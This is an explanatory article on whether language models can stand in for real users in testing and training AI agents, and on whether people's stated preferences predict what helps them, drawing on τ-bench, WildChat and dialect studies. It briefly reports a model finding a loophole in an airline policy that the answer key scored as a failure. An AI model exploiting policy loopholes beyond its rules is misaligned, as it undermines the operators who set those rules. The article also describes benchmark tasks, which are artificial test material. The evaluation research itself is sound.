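# Can language models stand in for diverse users, and do users' stated preferences predict what helps them?

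## What are simulated users and stated preferences used for?

A user simulator, or simulated user, is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they take in text and produce text. A stated preference is what a person says they favour, usually by picking the better of two answers. People who build AI systems use both because it is slow and expensive to watch real people use a system and find out afterwards whether it helped them. They can have a simulated user take the person's place, or ask real people what they prefer instead of checking what helped them. The accuracy of either substitute has to be measured, and it may differ from user to user.

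### Why testing an agent takes a user who replies

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or a search engine. While a plain chatbot can describe a shop's returns policy, an agent can look up the order, check it against the policy and issue the refund. What an agent writes can therefore differ from what it does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an agent that writes that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

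A test for earlier language models could be a question, an answer and a marking key. That doesn't work for an agent that serves customers, because customers rarely put everything in their first message. A customer might write that they want to exchange an item, and the agent has to ask which item, from which order, and for what. A fixed script of customer messages would soon stop making sense, since the third message might answer a question that this particular agent never asked. The test therefore needs a person or a program to reply to the agent during the conversation.

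People can test interactive agents, but developers usually look for an alternative. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive, and comparisons between agents become hard to repeat. After changing an agent, a developer would like to test it with the same user, who makes the same request and doesn't remember the earlier test.

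### One τ-bench task from start to finish

Researchers have used a test called τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user") to compare simulated customers with real ones. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Sierra's March 2026 announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes the current version.

In one retail task, a simulated user plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard. The task starts with a database of customers, orders and products, a written policy that the agent must follow, and an instruction that only the simulated user receives. The instruction gives the user a name, a postcode and a goal, which is to swap the mechanical keyboard from a recent order for a similar one that is full size and backlit, with clicky switches. If the shop has none, the user should accept one without the backlight. The agent never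 sees this instruction and has to learn its contents through the conversation.

The simulated user first asks to exchange a keyboard. The agent asks for a name and postcode, then finds the account with a tool call, which is a short structured command that ordinary software executes. It makes another call to fetch the order, which shows that the keyboard has arrived and can therefore be exchanged. It then lists the keyboards in stock with a further call and reports that none is clicky, full size and backlit. The simulated user brings up the fallback. The agent spells out the exchange, the price difference and the payment method, and waits for an explicit yes, because the policy requires one before any change to the database. After the simulated user says yes, the agent records the exchange with a last tool call, and the simulated user sends a stop signal.

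A program then scores each conversation as a pass or a fail. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions for passing. The final database must be identical to the single correct end state, and the agent's messages must contain any information the task asked for, which the program checks by searching for exact strings of text. An agent that charges the right keyboard to the wrong card fails, and politeness doesn't affect the score. The agent's success rate is the share of conversations that pass.

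The score is attributed to the agent, but it depends a good deal on what the simulated user says. If the simulated user doesn't mention that it would accept a keyboard without a backlight, the agent has no reason to offer one, and the conversation counts as the agent's failure. If the simulated user puts the whole instruction in its opening message, the agent has much less to do.

The answer key can also be flawed. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from a successor test, τ²-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the key allowed for, but the test marked this as a failure. For the 2026 version, Sierra corrected retail, airline and telecom tasks that had wrong expected actions or ambiguous wording, so success rates on the original and corrected tasks are not directly comparable.

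Simulated users are appealing because they save time. Language models vary from run to run, so developers repeat each task, and five runs of all 165 tasks make 825 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues allowed their human participants 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. At that pace, testing one version of one agent would take people about 120 to 140 hours. With simulated users, the conversations can all run at once.

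### What else simulated users do

In τ-bench the simulated user only plays the customer in a test, but developers also use simulated users to train agents. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. One is to generate large numbers of conversations between a simulator and an agent, then train a model to imitate them. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out on the simulated user, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. Dialogue researchers were already training systems against rule-based and statistical simulators in the 2000s. An unrealistic simulator used in training affects how the agent behaves, whereas one used in a test produces a wrong score that someone may later correct. If the simulated customers in training never lose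 patience, for example, the agent gets no practice with impatient ones.

Simulated users also judge the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, evaluate this separately from generating user turns, since a model could be good at one and poor at the other. The judging model answers a questionnaire like one a customer might get after a chat: whether the agent solved the problem, how much effort it took, and whether the customer would use the service again. In open-ended work, the user judges during the conversation. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues study sessions in which people and agents build web apps, games and design assets together, and the user looks at a draft and either asks for changes or accepts it. No database holds the correct end state of a game, so evaluation depends largely on the user's decision to accept, whereas τ-bench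 uses an automatic score.

Simulated users are easy to confuse with synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer survey questions as if they were a described person. A researcher writes a prompt describing, say, a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes in most elections, and asks the model what that person thinks of a new tax. Cost drives this practice too. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Pollsters also call synthetic respondents "silicon samples", or "digital twins" when each model stands for a particular real person. Smith (2026) tests such twins for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*.

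Synthetic survey respondents and simulated users need different checks. Synthetic respondents work if the distribution of their answers matches the real group's. A simulated user has to respond over many turns to an agent that may misunderstand it, and it has to misunderstand the agent about as often as a person would. A model could reproduce the share of Kenyans who support a policy and still not write to a shop's help desk the way any Kenyan customer would. So evidence about synthetic respondents only partly applies to simulated users.

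### How a choice between two answers trains a model

In preference training, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to requests. They adjust it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual formula, if the two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that score well. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use a reward model because training involves far more answers than people could read.

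Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use the same kind of vote to rank finished models by which answers visitors prefer, as Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. Both uses treat the vote as a measure of helpfulness, which assumes that people can tell which answer will help them just by looking. Often the person voting never has to act on the answer, and even someone with a real problem to solve can only predict which answer will help when they vote.

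### Four things that "the better answer" can mean

Suppose a student has a test on compound interest on Friday and a chatbot offers two explanations. The short one gives the formula and a worked example. The long one makes her calculate several years of interest by hand before the formula appears. Her stated preference is the one she picks when asked which is better, in this case the short one.

On Wednesday evening, without being asked, she opens the long explanation and works through it because her homework includes a problem that the short one doesn't cover. Economists call this choice a revealed preference, and it contradicts her vote. Afterwards she gives the long explanation two stars out of five because it was tiring. This rating measures her satisfaction after use. On Friday she gets seven questions out of ten right. Her score is a measured outcome, meaning something that happened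 to her after she used the answer.

Any of these can disagree with any other. Revealed preference may look like the tough-minded measure, but it is still a choice made with what she knew on Wednesday, and it may reflect nothing more than which tab was open. Her star rating does draw on experience, though only of the explanation she used; she can't feel the mark that the other one would have got her. The seven out of ten doesn't settle the matter by itself either, for the same reason. To learn which explanation teaches better, someone has to assign the two at random to many students and compare their marks. (And if all she wanted was to get the homework done, the test measures something she never asked for.)

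Measured outcomes are scarce because they take time and require both a comparison and something that can be scored. A vote takes a few seconds and works for any request, including one for a poem, so developers have far more votes than outcomes. This imbalance is a problem because votes can fail to pick out the answers that help, as Balepur and colleagues found.

### Why the two questions belong together

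Simulated users and stated preferences come from different research communities, but they can go wrong in similar ways, and the errors are easy to miss for the same reasons.

An average can hide errors that affect a small group. Suppose one customer in twenty speaks a dialect that the simulator imitates badly, and the test overstates the agent's success with those customers by 20 percentage points but is accurate for everyone else. The overall success rate is then off by only one point, which would look like ordinary variation between runs. Yet the agent's real success rate with those customers is far below its published score. This example is plausible because Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users matched some groups of English speakers less well than others. Pooling votes can hide a minority's needs in the same way. If one voter in twenty needs a different kind of explanation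 from the rest, a reward model fitted to everyone's votes can predict most of them correctly and still steer the trained model away from what those voters need.

These errors also stay hidden when developers test a system on the same signal they trained it on. Balepur and colleagues note that a gap between preference and help often goes unnoticed because developers both train and evaluate on preferences. An answer style that people like but that doesn't help them will improve both training and evaluation scores. The same problem arises when developers train and test an agent with the same simulated user. Only observing real people can expose the error, and only for the kinds of people recruited, so speakers of less-studied dialects and people outside the usual recruitment pools have the least protection.

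When a simulated user also acts as the judge, developers use the model's output in place of a real person's opinion of the agent, and use that opinion in place of evidence that the agent helped. A high rating can be wrong because real users would have complained, or because they would have been just as pleased but no better off, and developers can't tell which from the rating alone.

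## Do simulated users behave like real users?

So far, simulated users don't behave like real users, and the difference is large enough to change an agent's score. In customer-service tests, simulated customers write longer and politer messages than people do, and most of them make the agent look better than it is. In ordinary chats, some of the newest models, when playing the user, dispute what the assistant tells them more often than people do. Measuring these differences requires real conversations, and comparing averages isn't enough.

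### Calibration error

An agent might complete 60% of tasks with simulated users and 60% with real ones, even though the simulation overstates its success on easy tasks and understates it on hard ones. The two errors cancel out. Calibration error avoids this by comparing success rates at each level of difficulty first and averaging afterwards:

calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*s* − *r*|

The sum runs over the difficulty levels. For each level, *n* is the number of tasks, *s* is the agent's success rate with simulated users and *r* is its success rate with real users; *N* is the total number of tasks. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a negative gap, so an underestimate can't offset an overestimate.

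Take an invented test with 100 tasks and two groups of real users:

| | Easy (25 tasks) | Medium (50 tasks) | Hard (25 tasks) | Average success | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated users | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% | |
| Real users, group A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 5 points |
| Real users, group B | 70% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 10 points |

For group A, the sum is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 5 percentage points. For group B, it is 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 10 percentage points. The agent succeeds equally often with both groups, and the simulated average is right for each. But the simulation is twice as far off for group B, mainly because it understates how often the agent fails those users on easy tasks.

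Calibration error would be above zero by chance alone, because any two samples of people differ a little and the gaps can't be negative. A simulator's error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error between two samples of real people. Small samples produce larger errors by chance, so a group with few conversations will tend to look badly simulated even if it isn't.

### 451 people in the customer's place

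In March 2026 Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a comparison of real and simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customer. Each participant saw the task instruction in a side panel, chatted with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each worked through all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, so the results cover models available up to early 2026.

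The comparison of behaviour has four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for or expresses uncertainty about things, and reactions when something goes wrong. Each dimension combines several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain "please", "thanks" or "sorry". For each count, a Dice score measures the overlap between the simulator's value *M* and the human value *H*:

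Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Equal values score 100. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. GPT-4o did far worse on short messages:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
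| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, for example, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, and for the order number if the customer had it, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". When later asked to identify the order, the participant wrote "I am not sure". The exchange took the participant eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, explaining that it didn't remember the order number, and later included the item, the order number and the refund method in its confirmation. Some simulators volunteer even more. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, averaged 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

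Real and simulated users also reacted differently to the agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the participant bluntly replied "Wrong reservation", then repeated it. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised for not knowing which booking it needed and asked the agent to help find it. The study's numbers on reactions to mistakes are less reliable than its examples, because the word counts cover every customer message, not just those that followed an error.

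Zhou, Sun and colleagues ranked the simulators by the average of six scores: the four behavioural dimensions, calibration error converted to a score out of 100, and agreement with people's survey answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 76.0, while one batch of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. Much of the difference comes from style, on which no simulator scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

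The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the complicated instructions.

It is tempting to conclude that polite, forthcoming simulators inflate the score because they are polite and forthcoming. The full table of results doesn't support such a direct link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between batches of people, yet it scored only 26.4 on communication style. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like a person overall and had a calibration error of 0.172. A simulator can evidently give a fair estimate of an agent's success while sounding nothing like a customer, and the reverse is also possible. (The difficulty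 levels complicate this a little. The researchers graded each task by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, so a task that only real people struggle with counts as easy.)

Models were also too generous when they filled in the survey. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the same conversations as the human participants. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range and its overall performance by 18%, and it was more willing than people to say it would use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The participants' judgments also often differed from τ-bench's automatic score.

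The human participants were paid to play customers, with no real air purifier to return, and most were native English speakers. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their part poorly or rushed the survey. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted. If the screening removed some careless or difficult customers, the true gap between simulated and real users is wider than the published one. A rerun with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent largely preserved the ranking of five simulators, but it included no new human conversations for comparison.

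### Simulated users are too alike

The Dice scores compare averages. If half of real customers wrote five words per message and half wrote 25, a simulator that always wrote 15 would match the average without resembling any real customer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of behaviour instead.

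The comparison started with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. A language model wrote down what the user was trying to achieve in each one, and a simulated user pursued that goal in a new conversation with an assistant. Another model then described how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation, ignoring the subject matter. The descriptions covered how users made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves, and what they did in each message, such as asking or agreeing.

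Software turned every description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and sorted them into 500 clusters. One cluster might hold users who give curt orders, another those who greet and thank the assistant. If curt users made up 4% of the real conversations and 0.2% of the simulated ones, the simulator would be missing a kind of person. If effusive users showed the opposite pattern, it would be inventing one. To add up such gaps, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where *P* is the share of real conversations in a cluster and *Q* the share of simulated ones:

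KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(*P*‖*Q*), compares the distribution of real users' behaviour, *P*, with that of simulated users, *Q*. It grows when behaviour that is common among real users is rare in the simulation. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a number that grows when behaviour that is common in the simulation is rare among real users. The Jensen-Shannon divergence captures both kinds of error by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and is zero when the distributions are identical.

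Among the general-purpose models in a test of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 behaved most like real users. Gemini's Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users was 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing, and GPT-5.4's was 0.248 and 0.479. By comparison, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini reproduced some demanding behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another. It failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users who give orders, and it added enthusiasm, thanks and farewells that real programmers rarely use.

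People seem to find the clusters meaningful. When 15 annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another, they identified the one from the other cluster 86.7% of the time. One weakness of the design is that the real users talked to ChatGPT while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, so some of the measured gap may come from users adapting to a different assistant. We can't tell how much from the comparison between real users, because both sides of it come from WildChat.

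If one simulator covers too narrow a range, several together might cover more. Mehri and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing one of two models to play the user in each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B increased it from 0.297 to 0.346 on coding. The gains are small because many simulators resemble each other much more than they resemble people. For the same reason, a developer who gets the same result with three different simulators has learned little about real users.

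### Customers who were free to leave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues told their participants what to want, so nobody in that study could lose interest in the task. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for a partner for an adult child. These customers were deciding whether to spend their own money, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a verified payment.

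Chen cut off real conversations at several points, gave a language model the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and had it write the parent's next message. Chen then used a language model to rate both the real and the simulated message on a scale of 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) and 4 (deciding to buy). Because both messages follow the same conversation, differences between them don't depend on how well the agent had done up to that point.

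In 374 conversations, a simulator based on Claude made parents who later paid too keen by an average of only 0.09 of a stage, but made parents who never paid too keen by 0.40 of a stage. Real non-buyers were resisting at 25.1% of the points tested and considering a purchase at 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers. The share about to buy was the same in both groups. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked what the service cost. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. A simulator based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave almost the same overall result.

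Chen then told the Claude simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 of a stage, but simulated buyers were now 0.19 of a stage too reluctant. The difference between the two groups' errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem because the simulator can't identify which users should lose interest.

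That conclusion sets too high a standard for a simulator, because a real parent knows things that aren't in the conversation, such as whether the family can afford the service. If, at some point in a conversation, half of the parents say they are busy and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and later pay, a perfect simulator would write each reply half the time. It would seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and not keen enough compared with the buyers, as the instructed simulator did. With buyers weighted at their real share of 28%, the instructed simulator's average error was about 0.02 of a stage, down from 0.31 without the instruction.

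Chen's data show that a simulator with an ordinary prompt is too interested in what the agent is selling. They also suggest that allowing it to lose interest removes most of the average error, at least in this setting. The data come from one company and one culture, in which parents often refuse indirectly, and a language model rather than a person assigned the stages.

### Tests of late-2026 models

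Newer models haven't closed the gap in τ-bench. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with them, compared with a reported 63.6% for real people. The March study reported the same human figure, but its agent was the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap of 19 to 21 points reflects a better agent. Simulators trained for the role came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

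In open-ended work, simulated users can take over part of the agent's job. In November, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues published a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, put code into its messages 3.46 times as often as the real users. A real user building a video game overlay complained that it was "just like not updating", while the simulated user named the faulty function calls and told the agent how to fix them. In another task, a simulated user answered "perfect" to an agent that had delivered a logo and a banner as image files, and gave the same verdict to an agent that had delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere.

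Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also checked whether existing scores would expose a bad simulator. They planted ten faults, for example by telling simulated users to approve broken work or by giving them a different goal. The behavioural index from the March study detected none of them. Its designers built it for customer service, and this test applied it to a different kind of work. Still, the result means that a good index score doesn't guarantee a simulator is reliable outside customer service.

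Other late-2026 results don't fit the picture of an overly agreeable user at all. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something that the user believed. Huang had language models write the user's next message and compared it with the real one. Pushback meant doubting or rejecting what the assistant had written, or insisting on one's own position. The results cover only users who replied:

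| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

The Claude figures come from 200 conversations, in which real users' rates were close to those in the table. All four simulators argued more than real users did. GPT-6 Luna objected as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed, while the two Claude models' objections depended on the assistant's position about as much as real users' did. After an endorsement, Luna also acknowledged the assistant's message 26.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for real users.

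These percentages come from labels by GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators, and Huang had no people label the messages under the same rules. Huang also picked out very clear challenges. Another judging model reproduced the direction of Luna's result, but a third found almost no gap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The high level of pushback from the Claude simulators is harder to attribute to the choice of labelling model, since Claude Opus 5.5 produced similar results when it labelled a sample of conversations.

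Simulators may be more dependable when the user has little to do. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that use apps on a person's behalf. The same agent scored 39.2, 44.5 and 41.8 on a measure of task completion when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, respectively, played the user. The test's designers also read 312 simulated replies and judged only four incorrect. But a person might not have given the same reply even when it was correct, and the comparison between models didn't include real users.

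### Three explanations for over-cooperation

The usual explanation is that companies train their models to be helpful. A model that has learned to move every conversation forward will also do so when it plays the customer, and Chen points out that its training includes few examples of people who brush off a question or stop replying. Mehri and colleagues provide direct evidence from writing tasks, where a small Qwen3.5 model behaved more like real users before its assistant training than after. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models.

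Huang's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, that training makes models agreeable in any role, because simulated users push back more than people do. A narrower version, that training makes models stay engaged in a conversation, fits the results better. An engaged model might haggle where a real parent would say "Busy", or correct a physics claim where a real user would move on. Both count as helpful contributions from an assistant.

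Assigned goals are a second possible explanation, but they can't account for the difference that Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured, because their human participants had assigned goals too. Chen's simulator had only a profile and a conversation to continue, and it still showed too much interest, so the problem can appear without an assigned goal. The assigned goal does limit τ-bench, where the simulated customer sends its stop signal once the instruction is satisfied and nothing in the set-up lets it decide that a refund isn't worth the trouble. Assigning goals to human participants also hides part of the error, because people who aren't free to leave behave more like simulators.

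The third explanation, that the simulator starts with all the information, doesn't account for the difference, because the human participants could also read the instruction throughout. They still gave the information in pieces, and some wrote that they weren't sure of details. The difference must come from how people and the simulator used the instruction. Typing takes effort for a person but not for a language model, and a person has to look back at the side panel for an order number that the model can copy without error.

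Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct this by prompting GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of the simulated customer's words in its first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, against 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate, displays of emotion became rarer, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The prompt changed several habits at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of early disclosure. A cleaner test would change only the timing of the simulated customer's disclosures.

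Changing the prompt has had limited success elsewhere too. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, found that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Asking for brevity and showing the model real examples both changed surface statistics like message length. But a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones still scored at least 0.85 after every change of prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chen's instruction worked better, perhaps because it addressed a single, well-defined fault.

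### Why a more capable model need not be a better simulator

In the March study, more capable models were better simulators only within the GPT series, where the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The small, early Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

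Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did poorly as a τ-bench customer, was one of the two best general-purpose simulators in the study by Mehri and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and how well a model simulates users can depend on both. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a similar split within a single study. Claude Sonnet 5 best reproduced the overall pattern of user behaviour, but a simulator running on the older and smaller GPT-5 mini produced the ranking of agents closest to the one based on real users' reactions.

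A model that simulates a customer must be capable enough to follow a long instruction and keep its facts straight. Otherwise, it makes the agent fail for reasons that have nothing to do with real customers. In Phan and colleagues' test, the success rate was about 15 points lower with small Qwen3.5 models as customers than with humans. Beyond that point, making a model a better assistant can make it a worse simulator, because developers reward complete, correct and clear messages. Real users leave things out, misunderstand, and hold mistaken beliefs, and a faithful simulation has to reproduce this in the right amounts.

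Keeping a model's own knowledge out of its simulation of a user is especially hard. In one of Huang's conversations, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, objected that it was wrong, even though Luna was supposed to hold that belief. Across all the conversations, when the assistant endorsed a claim that a judging model rated correct, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time and real users 7.2%. When the endorsed claim was rated incorrect, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time and real users 12.2%. People who know something have a similar difficulty predicting the behaviour of those who don't, which economists call the curse of knowledge.

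Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed with the user. When the assistant endorsed an incorrect claim, pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, pushback barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. If excess knowledge were the whole problem, both rates should have fallen noticeably. Part of the improvement may have come from telling Luna which cue to react to.

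## Are simulated users less accurate for some groups of English speakers?

In the main experiment on this question, simulated customers predicted an agent's average success almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English (SAE), but overestimated it by about 11 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE is a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be walking to school" describes a habit, and "she fun" leaves out the "is". The experiment gives good evidence that the agent did worse with AAVE speakers, but much weaker evidence about why it did worse or whether flaws in the simulated customers caused the overestimate.

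### Nine groups, 18 tasks

Seshadri and colleagues first ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. In one of the easiest tasks, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. In a harder task, which succeeded in two of the five runs, the customer's card has $1,131 left and the order costs over $1,160, so they ask to split the payment. If that's impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If they can't do that either, they want to switch every item to its cheapest version or, as a last resort, cancel the order.

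The participants formed nine groups. Six were American, with SAE and AAVE speakers each split into three age bands, and the other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except that the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. They recruited through Prolific except in Nigeria, where participants recruited people they knew. Each person did two tasks from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

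The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions, replacing "Yusuf Rossi" with "User b63", for example. This kept people from acting out someone else's identity. It also meant that the simulated customer had no age, country or dialect, and that the researchers compared every group with the same set of simulated conversations.

### Lower success with AAVE speakers

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
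| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The overall gap in success is 11.2 points. SAE speakers still had about 1.8 times the odds of success in a statistical model that accounted for age, education, experience with AI, task difficulty and each person doing four tasks. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

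Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that the disparity grows with age, from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. The gap among the oldest is statistically significant, but the 22 AAVE speakers in that group held only 88 conversations. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 to 31 points. The growth with age is less certain still. The oldest group's gap exceeds the youngest group's by about 10 points, and that difference has a standard error of 8 or 9. (Both calculations treat conversations as independent, which makes them look a little more precise than they are.)

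Country made less difference. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate ranged from 41.0% to 49.2% across countries, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The calibration error for Indian participants was 18.9, as high as for AAVE speakers of the same age, and the researchers say simulated users represent these two groups worst. But each group had only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, which gives its calibration error a standard error of nearly 4 points by a rough calculation. The 6-point difference between young Indian participants and young SAE speakers could therefore easily be due to chance.

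Seshadri and colleagues presented the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main findings were the same as in the first version from January.

### What went wrong in the failed conversations

τ-bench's automatic scoring shows what kinds of mistake the agent made. It can take the right action with a wrong detail, such as a refund to the wrong card. It can also miss an action, take an extra one, or fail to give the customer some information that the task asked for. A conversation can contain several of these.

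| Share of conversations | Wrong detail | Missing action | Extra action | Wrong or missing information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated users | 32.2% | 17.8% | 5.6% | 31.4% |
| SAE speakers | 25.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| AAVE speakers | 39.0% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| Nigeria | 33.8% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| Kenya | 38.5% | 17.2% | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| India | 33.3% | 18.2% | 7.9% | 20.4% |

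Most of the difference between the two American groups comes from errors in the details. For example, when an AAVE speaker wanted an exchange, the agent often made one but exchanged the wrong item or charged the wrong account. Either the agent misread what the person wrote, or the person didn't write what the instruction called for.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to find out who caused the failures. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 22 failures and the user alone for 18; with people, the counts were 11 and 28. People were ambiguous, misunderstood things or did only part of what the instruction asked. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore see too many execution failures and too few misunderstandings.

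Some of those human failures wouldn't be failures outside the experiment. Suppose a participant with the $1,131 card skips the fallbacks and immediately asks to cancel the order. The agent cancels it, but τ-bench marks the task as failed because the database doesn't match the answer key. A real customer who asked for a cancellation would have got what they wanted. So the score depends on how closely people follow complicated written instructions as well as on how well the agent serves them.

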